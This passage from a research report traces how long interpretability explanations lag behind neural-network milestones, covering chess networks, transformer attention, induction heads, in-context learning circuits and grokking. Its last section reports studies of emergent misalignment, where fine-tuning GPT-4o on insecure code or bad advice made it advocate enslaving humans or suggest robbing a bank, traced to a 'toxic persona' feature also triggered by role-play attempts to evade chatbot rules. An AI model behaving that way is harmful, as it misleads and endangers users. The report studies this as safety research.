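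Lin and colleagues used the features to trace individual decisions. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. They traced the mistake to features that put too much weight on defending against an enemy threat, and supported this by changing those features. Encouragingly, two groups using different methods on different Leela networks both found excessive caution. But tracing a decision in one position does not yet explain how the network finds checkmates in general, and the behaviour of the Sokoban-playing agent remains much better explained than anything in chess.

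### The lag in Go and in chess

| Game and grade | Explanation | Network explained | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, grade 1 | *Explaining AlphaGo* | substitute | January 2019 | 3 years |
| Go, grade 2 | Du, ladders | substitute (Leela Zero) | March 2023 | 7 years 2 months |
| Go, grade 3 | none | | | more than 10 years |
| Chess, grade 1 | McGrath and colleagues | AlphaZero | November 2021 | 3 years 11 months |
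| Chess, grade 2 | Jenner and colleagues | substitute (Leela Chess Zero) | June 2024 | 6 years 6 months |
| Chess, grade 3 | none | | | 9 years so far |

Grade 4 is also empty for both games. The first date is the least certain, because *Explaining AlphaGo* (2019) tried to break down a Go network's evaluation into contributions from combinations of stones, which is a borderline case for grade 1. The grade 2 lag for Go would be 5 years 5 months if measured from AlphaGo Zero, the program that Leela Zero copies.

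Only DeepMind's researchers and their collaborators have been able to study AlphaZero's internals. Their published work identifies concepts in the network or teaches them to people, but it doesn't trace the network's computations. All the causal evidence comes from substitute networks. This is a small concern for Go, because Leela Zero has almost the same design as AlphaGo Zero and learned in the same way. The chess substitute is less similar. AlphaZero was a convolutional network that learned from its own games, whereas the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied is a transformer that learned from an earlier model's games. AlphaZero's network may therefore have looked ahead in a very different way, or not at all.

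## The transformer and its first explained circuits (2017)

In June 2017, a team at Google introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). Nearly every large language model now uses this network design, but the team built it for translation. On a standard English-to-German test, it scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier system, which combined several networks, scored 26.4.

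In May 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights, could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) called this in-context learning. A user might type several English words with their French translations and then one more English word, and GPT-3 would give its French translation. Its weights don't change, so anything it picks up from the examples exists only in its activations. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 got 64.3% of questions right without examples and 71.2% with them. Its predecessor GPT-2 had shown a much weaker form of the ability in 2019.

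The lag should be measured separately for the transformer and in-context learning, because Google's researchers chose every operation in the transformer, but nobody designed in-context learning. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next piece of text. Brown and colleagues did not know whether the model learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks it had seen in training, and they called understanding how in-context learning works an important unexplored direction.

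### How attention works

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Attention heads move information between tokens, as they do between squares in the chess transformer. From each token's vector, a head computes a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what to look for, the key encodes what a token offers, and the value is the information that the head copies. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the head computes

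$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key and softmax is the function with which AlexNet turns scores into probabilities.

Take the text "the cat slept" and suppose that keys have four numbers, so $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$. The head multiplies the query of "slept" with each key:

| Token | Query times key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Attention weight |
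|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| cat | 4 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.67 |
| slept | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.24 |

The head's output at "slept" is 0.09 times the value of "the", 0.67 times the value of "cat", and 0.24 times the value of "slept", added together. Researchers say the head attends mostly to "cat". In models that generate text, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens.

Each layer runs several heads in parallel, then passes each token's vector separately through a block of ordinary neurons called an MLP. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the token's vector instead of replacing it, and this running total is called the residual stream. If an early head adds information to the vector for "slept" that the subject is a cat, every later component can use that information. The total at the last token determines a score for each possible next token. Because the total is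 a sum of separate outputs, researchers can calculate how much each head contributed directly to a score.

### Heads that follow grammar

Vaswani and colleagues gave some description of what attention heads do in the same paper that introduced the transformer. They included pictures of attention weights and remarked that many heads seemed to follow the syntax or meaning of sentences.

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues checked this systematically in BERT, a transformer that Google had trained to fill in missing words. For each word, they treated the other word that a head attended to most as that head's prediction. They compared the predictions of all 144 heads with grammatical annotations and with a simple rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance.

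| Relation | Best head | Fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the") to its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Subject to its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Individual heads were very good at particular relations, but none followed grammar in general. A probe that combined all the heads found the right grammatical parent for 77% of words. The same probe did much worse on a BERT whose weights were random apart from its initial word vectors.

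In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of the attention fell on a marker that separates passages of text. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it can't attend to nothing. Clark and colleagues suspected that heads attend to the marker when their usual function doesn't apply. They supported this by calculating that small changes in attention to the marker would barely affect BERT's output.

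These are grade 1 findings. Voita, Talbot and colleagues had obtained some causal evidence a month earlier, in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (May 2019), by pruning heads from translation transformers. Heads with recognisable roles, such as following syntax or attending to the neighbouring word, tended to be pruned last, and removing 38 of one network's 48 encoder heads barely reduced translation quality. This is borderline grade 2 evidence, because it shows that heads with recognisable roles matter more than others, but not that each one matters because of its apparent role.

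### Is attention an explanation?

Many researchers had gone further and treated attention weights as reasons for a prediction. If a model classified a film review as negative and attended mostly to the word "waste", they took "waste" to be the reason. In February 2019, Jain and Wallace tested this in *Attention is not Explanation* by changing the weights. For one such review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the rest of the network, and the prediction stayed the same. They could do this for many inputs in a range of tasks. The attention weights also agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted.

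Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied in August that some of these tests proved little. On a news-sorting task, a model with equal attention to every word did almost as well as the original (0.960 against 0.964 on F1, an accuracy score), so one would expect the weights to change freely without affecting the predictions. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had invented new weights for each input separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter were able to train whole models that gave the same predictions with different attention, but the attention usually could not move as far from the original as it did when weights were invented for each input.

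They then gave the attention weights to a simpler network that looked at each word without its context. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones, so the original weights contained useful information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide a plausible account of a prediction, but that the existence of alternatives should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account.

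On this report's scale, the claim about "waste" fails at grade 2 because the change it predicts does not happen. Both papers mainly studied recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, so their results do not automatically apply to transformers, but the main reason for caution probably does. By the later layers, each token's vector already contains information from other tokens, so a large weight on "waste" doesn't show that the head copied anything about that word.

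### Two heads that complete a pattern

An attention map shows where a head gets its information, but an explanation of the mechanism also has to cover what the head copies and what later layers do with it. In December 2021 Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, provided a way to work this out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They studied transformers with no MLPs and at most two layers of attention. The central idea, which Sawant and Krejčí (2026) summarise in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, is to split each head into two circuits. The query-key circuit determines where the head attends, and the output-value circuit determines what it copies from there.

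In a one-layer model, leaving out some rescaling, the scores for the token after position $i$ are

$$W_U x_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} \alpha^h_{ij}\, W_U W^h_{OV}\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the initial vector of token $j$, $\alpha^h_{ij}$ is head $h$'s attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, $W^h_{OV}$ sets what the head copies, and $W_U$ turns a vector into scores. The first term can only represent which token tends to follow which, such as "York" after "New". Each head adds patterns of three tokens with a gap. For example, if "keep" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "in", then "mind" becomes more likely to come next. Researchers can read all of this from the weights.

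A second layer makes the model more powerful because its heads can use the output of the first layer's heads. The main discovery was the induction head, which completes a repeated pattern by predicting B after A B ... A. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the induction head predicts "Sally".

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from "Sally" to the token just before it. It adds to the vector of "Sally" the information that the preceding token was "Aunt".
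2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query at the second "Aunt" that looks for a token preceded by "Aunt". The key at "Sally" matches, thanks to the information from step 1.
3. The induction head therefore attends to "Sally", and its output-value circuit copies that token and raises its score as the next word.

This method needs at least two layers, because without step 1 the vector of "Sally" has no record of what came before it. The mechanism doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so researchers look for induction heads with a sequence of random tokens repeated once. Ordinary knowledge of language doesn't help with such a sequence, and a model can predict the second half only by copying the first. This grade 3 explanation came four and a half years after the transformer appeared, and it covers a small behaviour in a toy substitute.

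### Mary, John and 26 heads

Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues traced a larger circuit in a real language model, GPT-2 small, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (November 2022). The model has 117 million weights and 144 heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers attributed this to 26 heads in seven groups.

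| Heads | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Previous-token | 2 | mark the word that follows the first "John" |
| Induction | 4 | use that mark to detect the repetition in another way |
| S-inhibition | 4 | bring this signal to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | attend to the remaining name and copy it |
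| Backup name mover | 8 | take over the copying if the name movers fail |
| Negative name mover | 2 | lower the score of the right name |

The model finds the repeated name, excludes it and copies the other one. Induction heads play a supporting role here that would have been hard to predict from the toy models.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues tested whether the circuit was faithful, complete and minimal. For faithfulness, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences, and the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". For completeness, they tested whether the circuit and the full model behaved alike after the same heads were removed from both. They usually did, but a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal made the two behave differently. For minimality, they tested whether removing each head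 made a difference once some of the others were gone.

That last condition was necessary because the backup heads take over when the name movers are silenced. The damage is then much less than expected, so a researcher who relied on simple knockouts could conclude that the name movers hardly matter. The account left unexplained much of what the MLPs do and why some heads make the right answer less likely. It is still a grade 3 explanation, and the first on this scale for something a working language model does with ordinary sentences.

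### Did induction heads explain in-context learning?

Completing "Aunt Sally" is a simple case of in-context learning, or using earlier text to predict later text. In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues used six lines of evidence in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* to argue that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, including in large models.

| Evidence | Causal? | Models |
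|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form during the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning suddenly improves | no | small and large |
| Changing the design so that induction heads form more easily shifts the improvement to match | yes | small |
| Removing induction heads from trained models reduces in-context learning | yes | small |
| Some heads that copy exact repetitions also match looser patterns, such as translated text | no | large |
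| The known mechanism could plausibly extend to looser matches | no | argument from small models |
| Measurements look alike across sizes | no | small to large |

The causal evidence was strong for small models without MLPs, but the evidence for models of up to 13 billion weights was correlational, as the researchers acknowledged. The 2024 survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* still called for more ablation studies and noted that the theory covered only attention heads, not MLPs.

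A less obvious limitation was how Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning. They defined it as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This is a reasonable measure of how well a model uses earlier text, but it doesn't directly measure the ability to learn tasks from examples, which GPT-3 was famous for.

### Inference or gradient descent?

Other researchers asked what in-context learning computes, leaving aside which heads do it. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed in November 2021 that it is implicit Bayesian inference. On this account, the model has met many tasks in training and uses the examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to infer which task $c$ the prompt contains. In simplified form,

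$$P(c \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) \propto P(c) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid c)$$

If two tasks start out equally likely and each example is four times as likely under one of them, three examples make that task 64 times as likely as the other. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues proved a result of this kind for idealised training data and observed in-context learning in small models trained on artificial text.

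In late 2022 several groups suggested that the model instead trains a small model within its activations. The simplest case is linear regression. Start with a weight of zero and take one gradient step of size $\eta$ on examples $(x_i, y_i)$. The new weight is $\eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, so the prediction for a new input $x_q$ is

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

One step of gradient descent on a linear model with zero initial weights gives the same prediction as an attention head without the softmax, with $x_q$ as the query, the $x_i$ as keys and the $y_i$ as values. For the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, a step size of 0.2 and a new input of 3, both calculations give $0.2 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 6$, which is correctly double the input. Akyürek et al. and von Oswald et al. found that small transformers trained on such problems behave much like standard regression methods.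 Dai et al. extended the analogy to language models and described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

Both theories describe how the examples relate to the answers, but not the steps in between, and each has trouble with real language models. If in-context learning only selects a familiar task, models should struggle when the examples contradict what they know. But Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that large models, unlike small ones, can follow examples in which the labels "positive" and "negative" have been swapped. A Bayesian can reply that relabelling is itself a task the model met in training, but if any new task can be added to the list afterwards, the theory predicts little. A single step of gradient descent on all the examples gives the same result whatever their order, while a language model's answers can depend heavily on the order. In January 2026, *Beyond the Black Box*,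 a survey of theories of language models, still described the mechanism as an open question.

### Heads that carry the task

In October 2023 Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, reported that a few heads carry a compact representation of the task itself. The method starts with prompts that all demonstrate one task, such as naming a country's capital, and averages each head's output over them. It then shuffles the answers in a prompt, so that the examples teach nothing, and inserts the average for one head. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer:

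$$P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{shuffled prompt, average inserted}) - P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

The sum of the best heads' average outputs is called a function vector. Adding it to a model's activations can make the model name capitals without any useful example in the prompt. In GPT-J, an open model, some of the heads involved were induction heads, but others did not copy repeated random tokens.

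Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, then compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. In seven of the models, none of the top 2% of induction heads were among the top 2% of function-vector heads. But heads' scores on the two measures were correlated, which had misled earlier researchers. Removing the strongest induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks taught by example, mainly because some of them also carried function vectors. When Yin and Steinhardt spared those heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy.

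On the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models. Their experiments were therefore sound, but many people concluded from them that induction heads explain how GPT-3 learns from examples, which was mostly wrong. Model size also contributed to the mistake, because the two kinds of head had similar effects in the 70-million-weight model.

Induction heads may still be a step toward function-vector heads. In the seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Alternatively, these heads may do several jobs at once, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied.

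### A lookup table inside the prompt

Function vectors identify parts of a model that matter, but they don't show how the model gets from examples to an answer. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, November 2026) gives a step-by-step account for one kind of task in three open models with 3 to 4 billion weights. The prompt labels complaints "bar" and compliments "foo", then ends with an unlabelled sentence. The labels are arbitrary, so the model can't have learned their meanings in training.

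About twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers attend from each label to the sentence before it and add that sentence's type to the label's vector. The vector for "bar" then contains both the label and the type of sentence it followed, a complaint. At the end of the prompt, other heads compute the type of the new sentence. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers then find the labels whose stored type matches and copy them, so they copy "bar" if the new sentence is a complaint.

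Two further mechanisms regulate the lookup. Heads in the early layers detect when a label has occurred twice and switch the readers on. Without this signal, the readers attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and favour no label. Clark and colleagues had suspected that BERT's heads used the separator token in a similar way. In addition, about two dozen "brake" heads work against the most recent label, which the model would otherwise favour.

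Gao and Gao tested each step by swapping activations between prompts that differed in a single respect. Exchanging the two labels affected the answer through the values at the label tokens, while replacing a complaint with a compliment affected it through the keys. Replacing one complaint with another made almost no difference. Removing twenty readers lowered the model's preference for the right label by 0.74 nats, halving the odds, while removing twenty random heads had no such effect. They chose the heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another. They also hand-built a tiny transformer that works this way. When they trained small ones from scratch, the switch appeared only if the training data penalised reading labels that had not recurred.

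They found no step that resembles gradient descent. Changing the order of the examples shifted the model's preference by more than a nat in half of the prompts, which also counts against a single gradient step over all the examples. A lookup suits this task, so the result is only weak evidence about regression. The evidence for induction heads is stronger. Gao and Gao describe the readers as induction heads that match the type of a sentence instead of an exact token. Such heads might score poorly on Yin and Steinhardt's test with repeated random tokens, so part of the 2022 theory may hold in a more abstract form.

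Several of Gao and Gao's predictions failed. A formula for how much each reader attends to matching labels worked for prompts with 12 examples but not 18. In two of the three models, removing the heads that detect repeated labels did not affect the answer as predicted. Doubling the output of three strong readers helped, but even larger increases could not make up for the loss of the other seventeen studied, so the readers are not interchangeable. Gao and Gao also do not know where about half of the switching signal comes from.

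### The lag on both clocks

| Milestone and grade | Explanation | Network explained | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, grade 1 | Vaswani and colleagues | original | June 2017 | none |
| Transformer, grade 2 | Voita, Talbot and colleagues | similar translation models | May 2019 | 1 year 11 months |
| Transformer, grade 3 | Elhage, Nanda and colleagues | toy substitute | December 2021 | 4 years 6 months |
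| In-context learning, grade 1 | Elhage, Nanda and colleagues | toy substitute | December 2021 | 1 year 7 months |
| In-context learning, grade 2 | Todd and colleagues | substitute (GPT-J) | October 2023 | 3 years 5 months |
| In-context learning, grade 3 | Gao and Gao | substitutes | November 2026 | 6 years 6 months |

No explanation has reached grade 4 on either clock, after more than nine years on one and more than six on the other. If grade 3 has to be met in a working language model, the lag for the transformer is 5 years 5 months, measured to the indirect-object circuit. Neither that circuit nor the induction head explains translation, the task that made the transformer famous.

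The dates for in-context learning depend on its definition. By Olsson and colleagues' measure, the lag at grade 2 is only 1 year 10 months, and if copying a repeated phrase counts as in-context learning, the grade 3 lag could end in 2021. Neither definition matches the ability that made GPT-3 notable. Gao and Gao's account comes closer, but it covers only two labels, short sentences and at most 12 examples, in models with about a fiftieth of GPT-3's weights. Yin and Steinhardt corrected the usual reading of the induction-head results only after nearly three years, so this account, now a month old, may also need correction.

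## Modular addition and emergent misalignment: explanations within a year

Researchers needed six and a half years to produce a tested, step-by-step account of how language models learn from examples in a prompt, and it covers only one kind of task. Two other puzzles took about a year or less to explain, at least in part. One was why small networks sometimes generalise long after memorising their training data, and the other was why a small amount of bad training data can make a chatbot malicious on unrelated subjects. Neither phenomenon is a capability milestone on the scale of AlexNet or GPT-3, but both help show what a short lag depends on.

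### Learning long after memorising

Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers to fill in the gaps in arithmetic tables (*Grokking*, 2022). The arithmetic was modular, so numbers wrapped around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 12, 10 + 5 = 3. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 4 comes after 3.

In one experiment, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps. It barely improved on the other half of the table until 100,000 steps, and it needed almost a million to become nearly perfect. The researchers called this late improvement grokking. It is puzzling because a network that has memorised its examples has almost no errors left to learn from.

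The same paper gave an initial grade 1 description by showing that the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition formed a ring when plotted.

### Addition on a circle

A year later, Nanda, Chan and colleagues explained the purpose of such a ring in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. The model generalised after about 10,000 passes through the training data, and they worked out its algorithm from the weights.

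1. The network turns each input $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, which give a position on a circle. Here $w = 2\pi k/113$, and the whole number $k$, called the frequency, sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie on the circle. This network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. Attention and neurons combine the two inputs using the identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
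$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. For every possible answer $c$, the output weights compute $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ and add up the results for the five frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, so that answer gets the highest score.

Take 10 + 5 modulo 12. With $k = 1$, each number corresponds to a multiple of 30°, so 10 becomes 300° and 5 becomes 150°. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, which is the position at 90°, or 3. Step 3 then scores the candidates:

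| Candidate $c$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 5$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| **3** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 9 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.13 higher than its neighbours. A second frequency raises its lead over the next-highest answers to 1, so using several frequencies helps the network.

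Nanda and colleagues tested the account by intervening on the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output greatly increased its error, while removing everything else reduced the error by 70%. Replacing the activations of 433 neurons with values calculated from simple trigonometric formulas did not change accuracy. According to the account, the output weights use only ten directions in the neurons' activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing those ten directions raised the network's loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 it would get by rating all 113 answers equally likely.

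This is a grade 3 explanation, and the researchers found broadly the same algorithm in networks with other depths and prime moduli. The explanation also comes close to grade 4, which is possible because the network performs only one task.

Nanda and colleagues also used the algorithm to study the sudden improvement, tracking two quantities during training. "Restricted loss" is the network's error when only the five frequencies remain in its output. "Excluded loss" is its error on the training data when only those frequencies are removed, so it shows how well the network would do from memory. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400 it gradually built the circular algorithm, although its answers to new sums were still poor. The jump came in the last phase, when weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks all weights, removed the memorised answers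 that had been masking the algorithm's output. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when a jump would happen, and the restricted loss can be calculated only by someone who knows which frequencies the finished network uses.

In *Omnigrok* (October 2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had already proposed a more general reason for the delay. A network with large weights can fit its training data easily, but it generalises well only if the overall size of its weights is in a middle range. If the weights start above that range, the network memorises quickly, and the weights then shrink slowly towards it. Liu and colleagues used this idea to induce grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it in arithmetic. Their account explains the timing but not how any network adds, so the two explanations complement each other.

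### A second algorithm for the same sums

Five months after Nanda and colleagues' paper, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that similar networks can add in a different way. A standard one-layer transformer trained on sums modulo 59 used the algorithm Nanda's team had found, which Zhong and Liu's team called the Clock. But when they fixed the attention so that the network always weighted both inputs equally, it learned one they called the Pizza.

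The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 5 and the midpoint between 2 and 4 both lie on the line from the centre to 3. All pairs with the same sum share a line in this way, so the network can identify the sum from the line. The weakness is that numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines meet. The scores for a single circle are

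$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

On the clock face, the extra factor is 0.97 for 10 + 11 but only 0.26 for 10 + 5. The network compensates for such low values by using several circles.

Zhong and colleagues told the algorithms apart by stripping each network down to one circle. The Pizza formula then accounted for 99% of the variation in the second network's scores, against 75% for the Clock formula. That network also failed completely at certain differences between $a$ and $b$, as the Pizza formula predicts, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. When they trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention, they found a sharp switch from one algorithm to the other, which took more attention in wider networks. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms at once, and many used neither.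 Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles.

Nanda and colleagues' explanation still holds for the network they studied, but not for every transformer that does modular addition. If a change in attention is enough to change the algorithm for adding two numbers, the doubt about using Leela Chess Zero as a substitute for AlphaZero is serious.

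McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the two algorithms are versions of a single one. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can identify a whole number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For instance, 10 is the only such number with remainders of 3 and 10. In their account, each neuron responds to a family of possible answers, and the families for different frequencies overlap most strongly at the right one. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and their experiments supported this. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly proposes that the Clock and the Pizza are different ways of breaking up the same geometric operation.

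Whether there are one or two algorithms thus depends partly on how detailed the explanation is. The shared description is enough to predict how many frequencies a network will learn, but predicting which sums it will get wrong after damage requires knowing whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza.

### Bad code and toxic characters

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. Fine-tuning is a short period of further training on specialised examples. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and advocated enslaving humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

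OpenAI published an explanation four months later, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The paper first showed that training a model on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect. One model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

They then compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on 44 test questions. They added each of these to the original GPT-4o's activations, one at a time, to see whether it made the answers malicious, and studied the ten with the strongest effect.

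The most powerful feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to get around a chatbot's rules by asking it to play a role. Adding the feature made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their bad behaviour. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Imitating a villain makes the model more likely to write insecure code, so fine-tuning on such code strengthens the imitation, including the villain's other bad behaviour.

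The feature also gave early warning, becoming substantially more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment became visible only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The misalignment also seemed easy to undo. After training on about 120 examples of secure code, the model gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time.

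A separate team published two related papers in June 2025, which Wang and colleagues summarise. In one, Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion weights. In the other, Soligo, Turner and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between good and bad answers to get a single direction, and found that removing it made several misaligned models behave better.

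This is solid grade 2 evidence after four months. It isn't grade 3 because it doesn't show how fine-tuning on code activates the persona, or how the persona then shapes an answer. Wang and colleagues write that understanding this may require work on circuits.

### Is it really a persona?

Studies in 2026 confirmed that such features affect behaviour but cast doubt on the simplest explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models. Strengthening a single feature in one of them made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so the misalignment was not just a result of disturbing the model. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found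 many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did, so the villainous content alone was not enough.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona account. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, closer questions tended to get more malicious answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and data. Models that were simply told to be evil showed no consistent pattern like this. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also predicted alignment scores from activations recorded before fine-tuning.

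The correlation overstates how predictable a single answer is, because Li and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer that worked best. It also doesn't rule out a persona, since fine-tuning could activate one more strongly for questions that resemble the training data. Their test of the shared direction is stronger evidence against that explanation. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%. At least in that model, the two kinds of training did not act through the same direction.

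The finding that misalignment is easy to reverse is also in doubt. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first found that 40 examples of good financial advice realigned a misaligned model, which then resisted further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. They used a different model and different data from OpenAI's, so their result does not refute the earlier one, but it shows how easily a superficial difference in answers can be mistaken for a change in the model's character.

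Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, made a first attempt to find the parts involved. They fine-tuned three versions of a model with three billion weights, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked the attention heads in each by how far they moved the activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. When they replaced the output of the top five heads with the original model's, misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial version, from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports, and from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine. Replacing random heads from the same layers had much less effect. The final test used only nine questions, with 16 answers each. All three versions learned from advice, so the difference that Li and colleagues found between advice and code remains unexplained. It is also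 not known what these heads read or write. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), published a month later, still calls the reason for such broad generalisation an open question.

### Would the speed carry over?

| Puzzle and grade | Explanation | Network explained | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking, grade 1 | Power and colleagues | original | January 2022 | none |
| Grokking, grades 2 and 3 | Nanda and colleagues | similar, smaller network | January 2023 | 1 year |
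| Emergent misalignment, grades 1 and 2 | Wang and colleagues | original (GPT-4o) | June 2025 | 4 months |
| Emergent misalignment, grade 3 | none | | | more than 1 year 9 months |

Counting from a workshop version of the grokking paper in May 2021 would add eight months to the second row.

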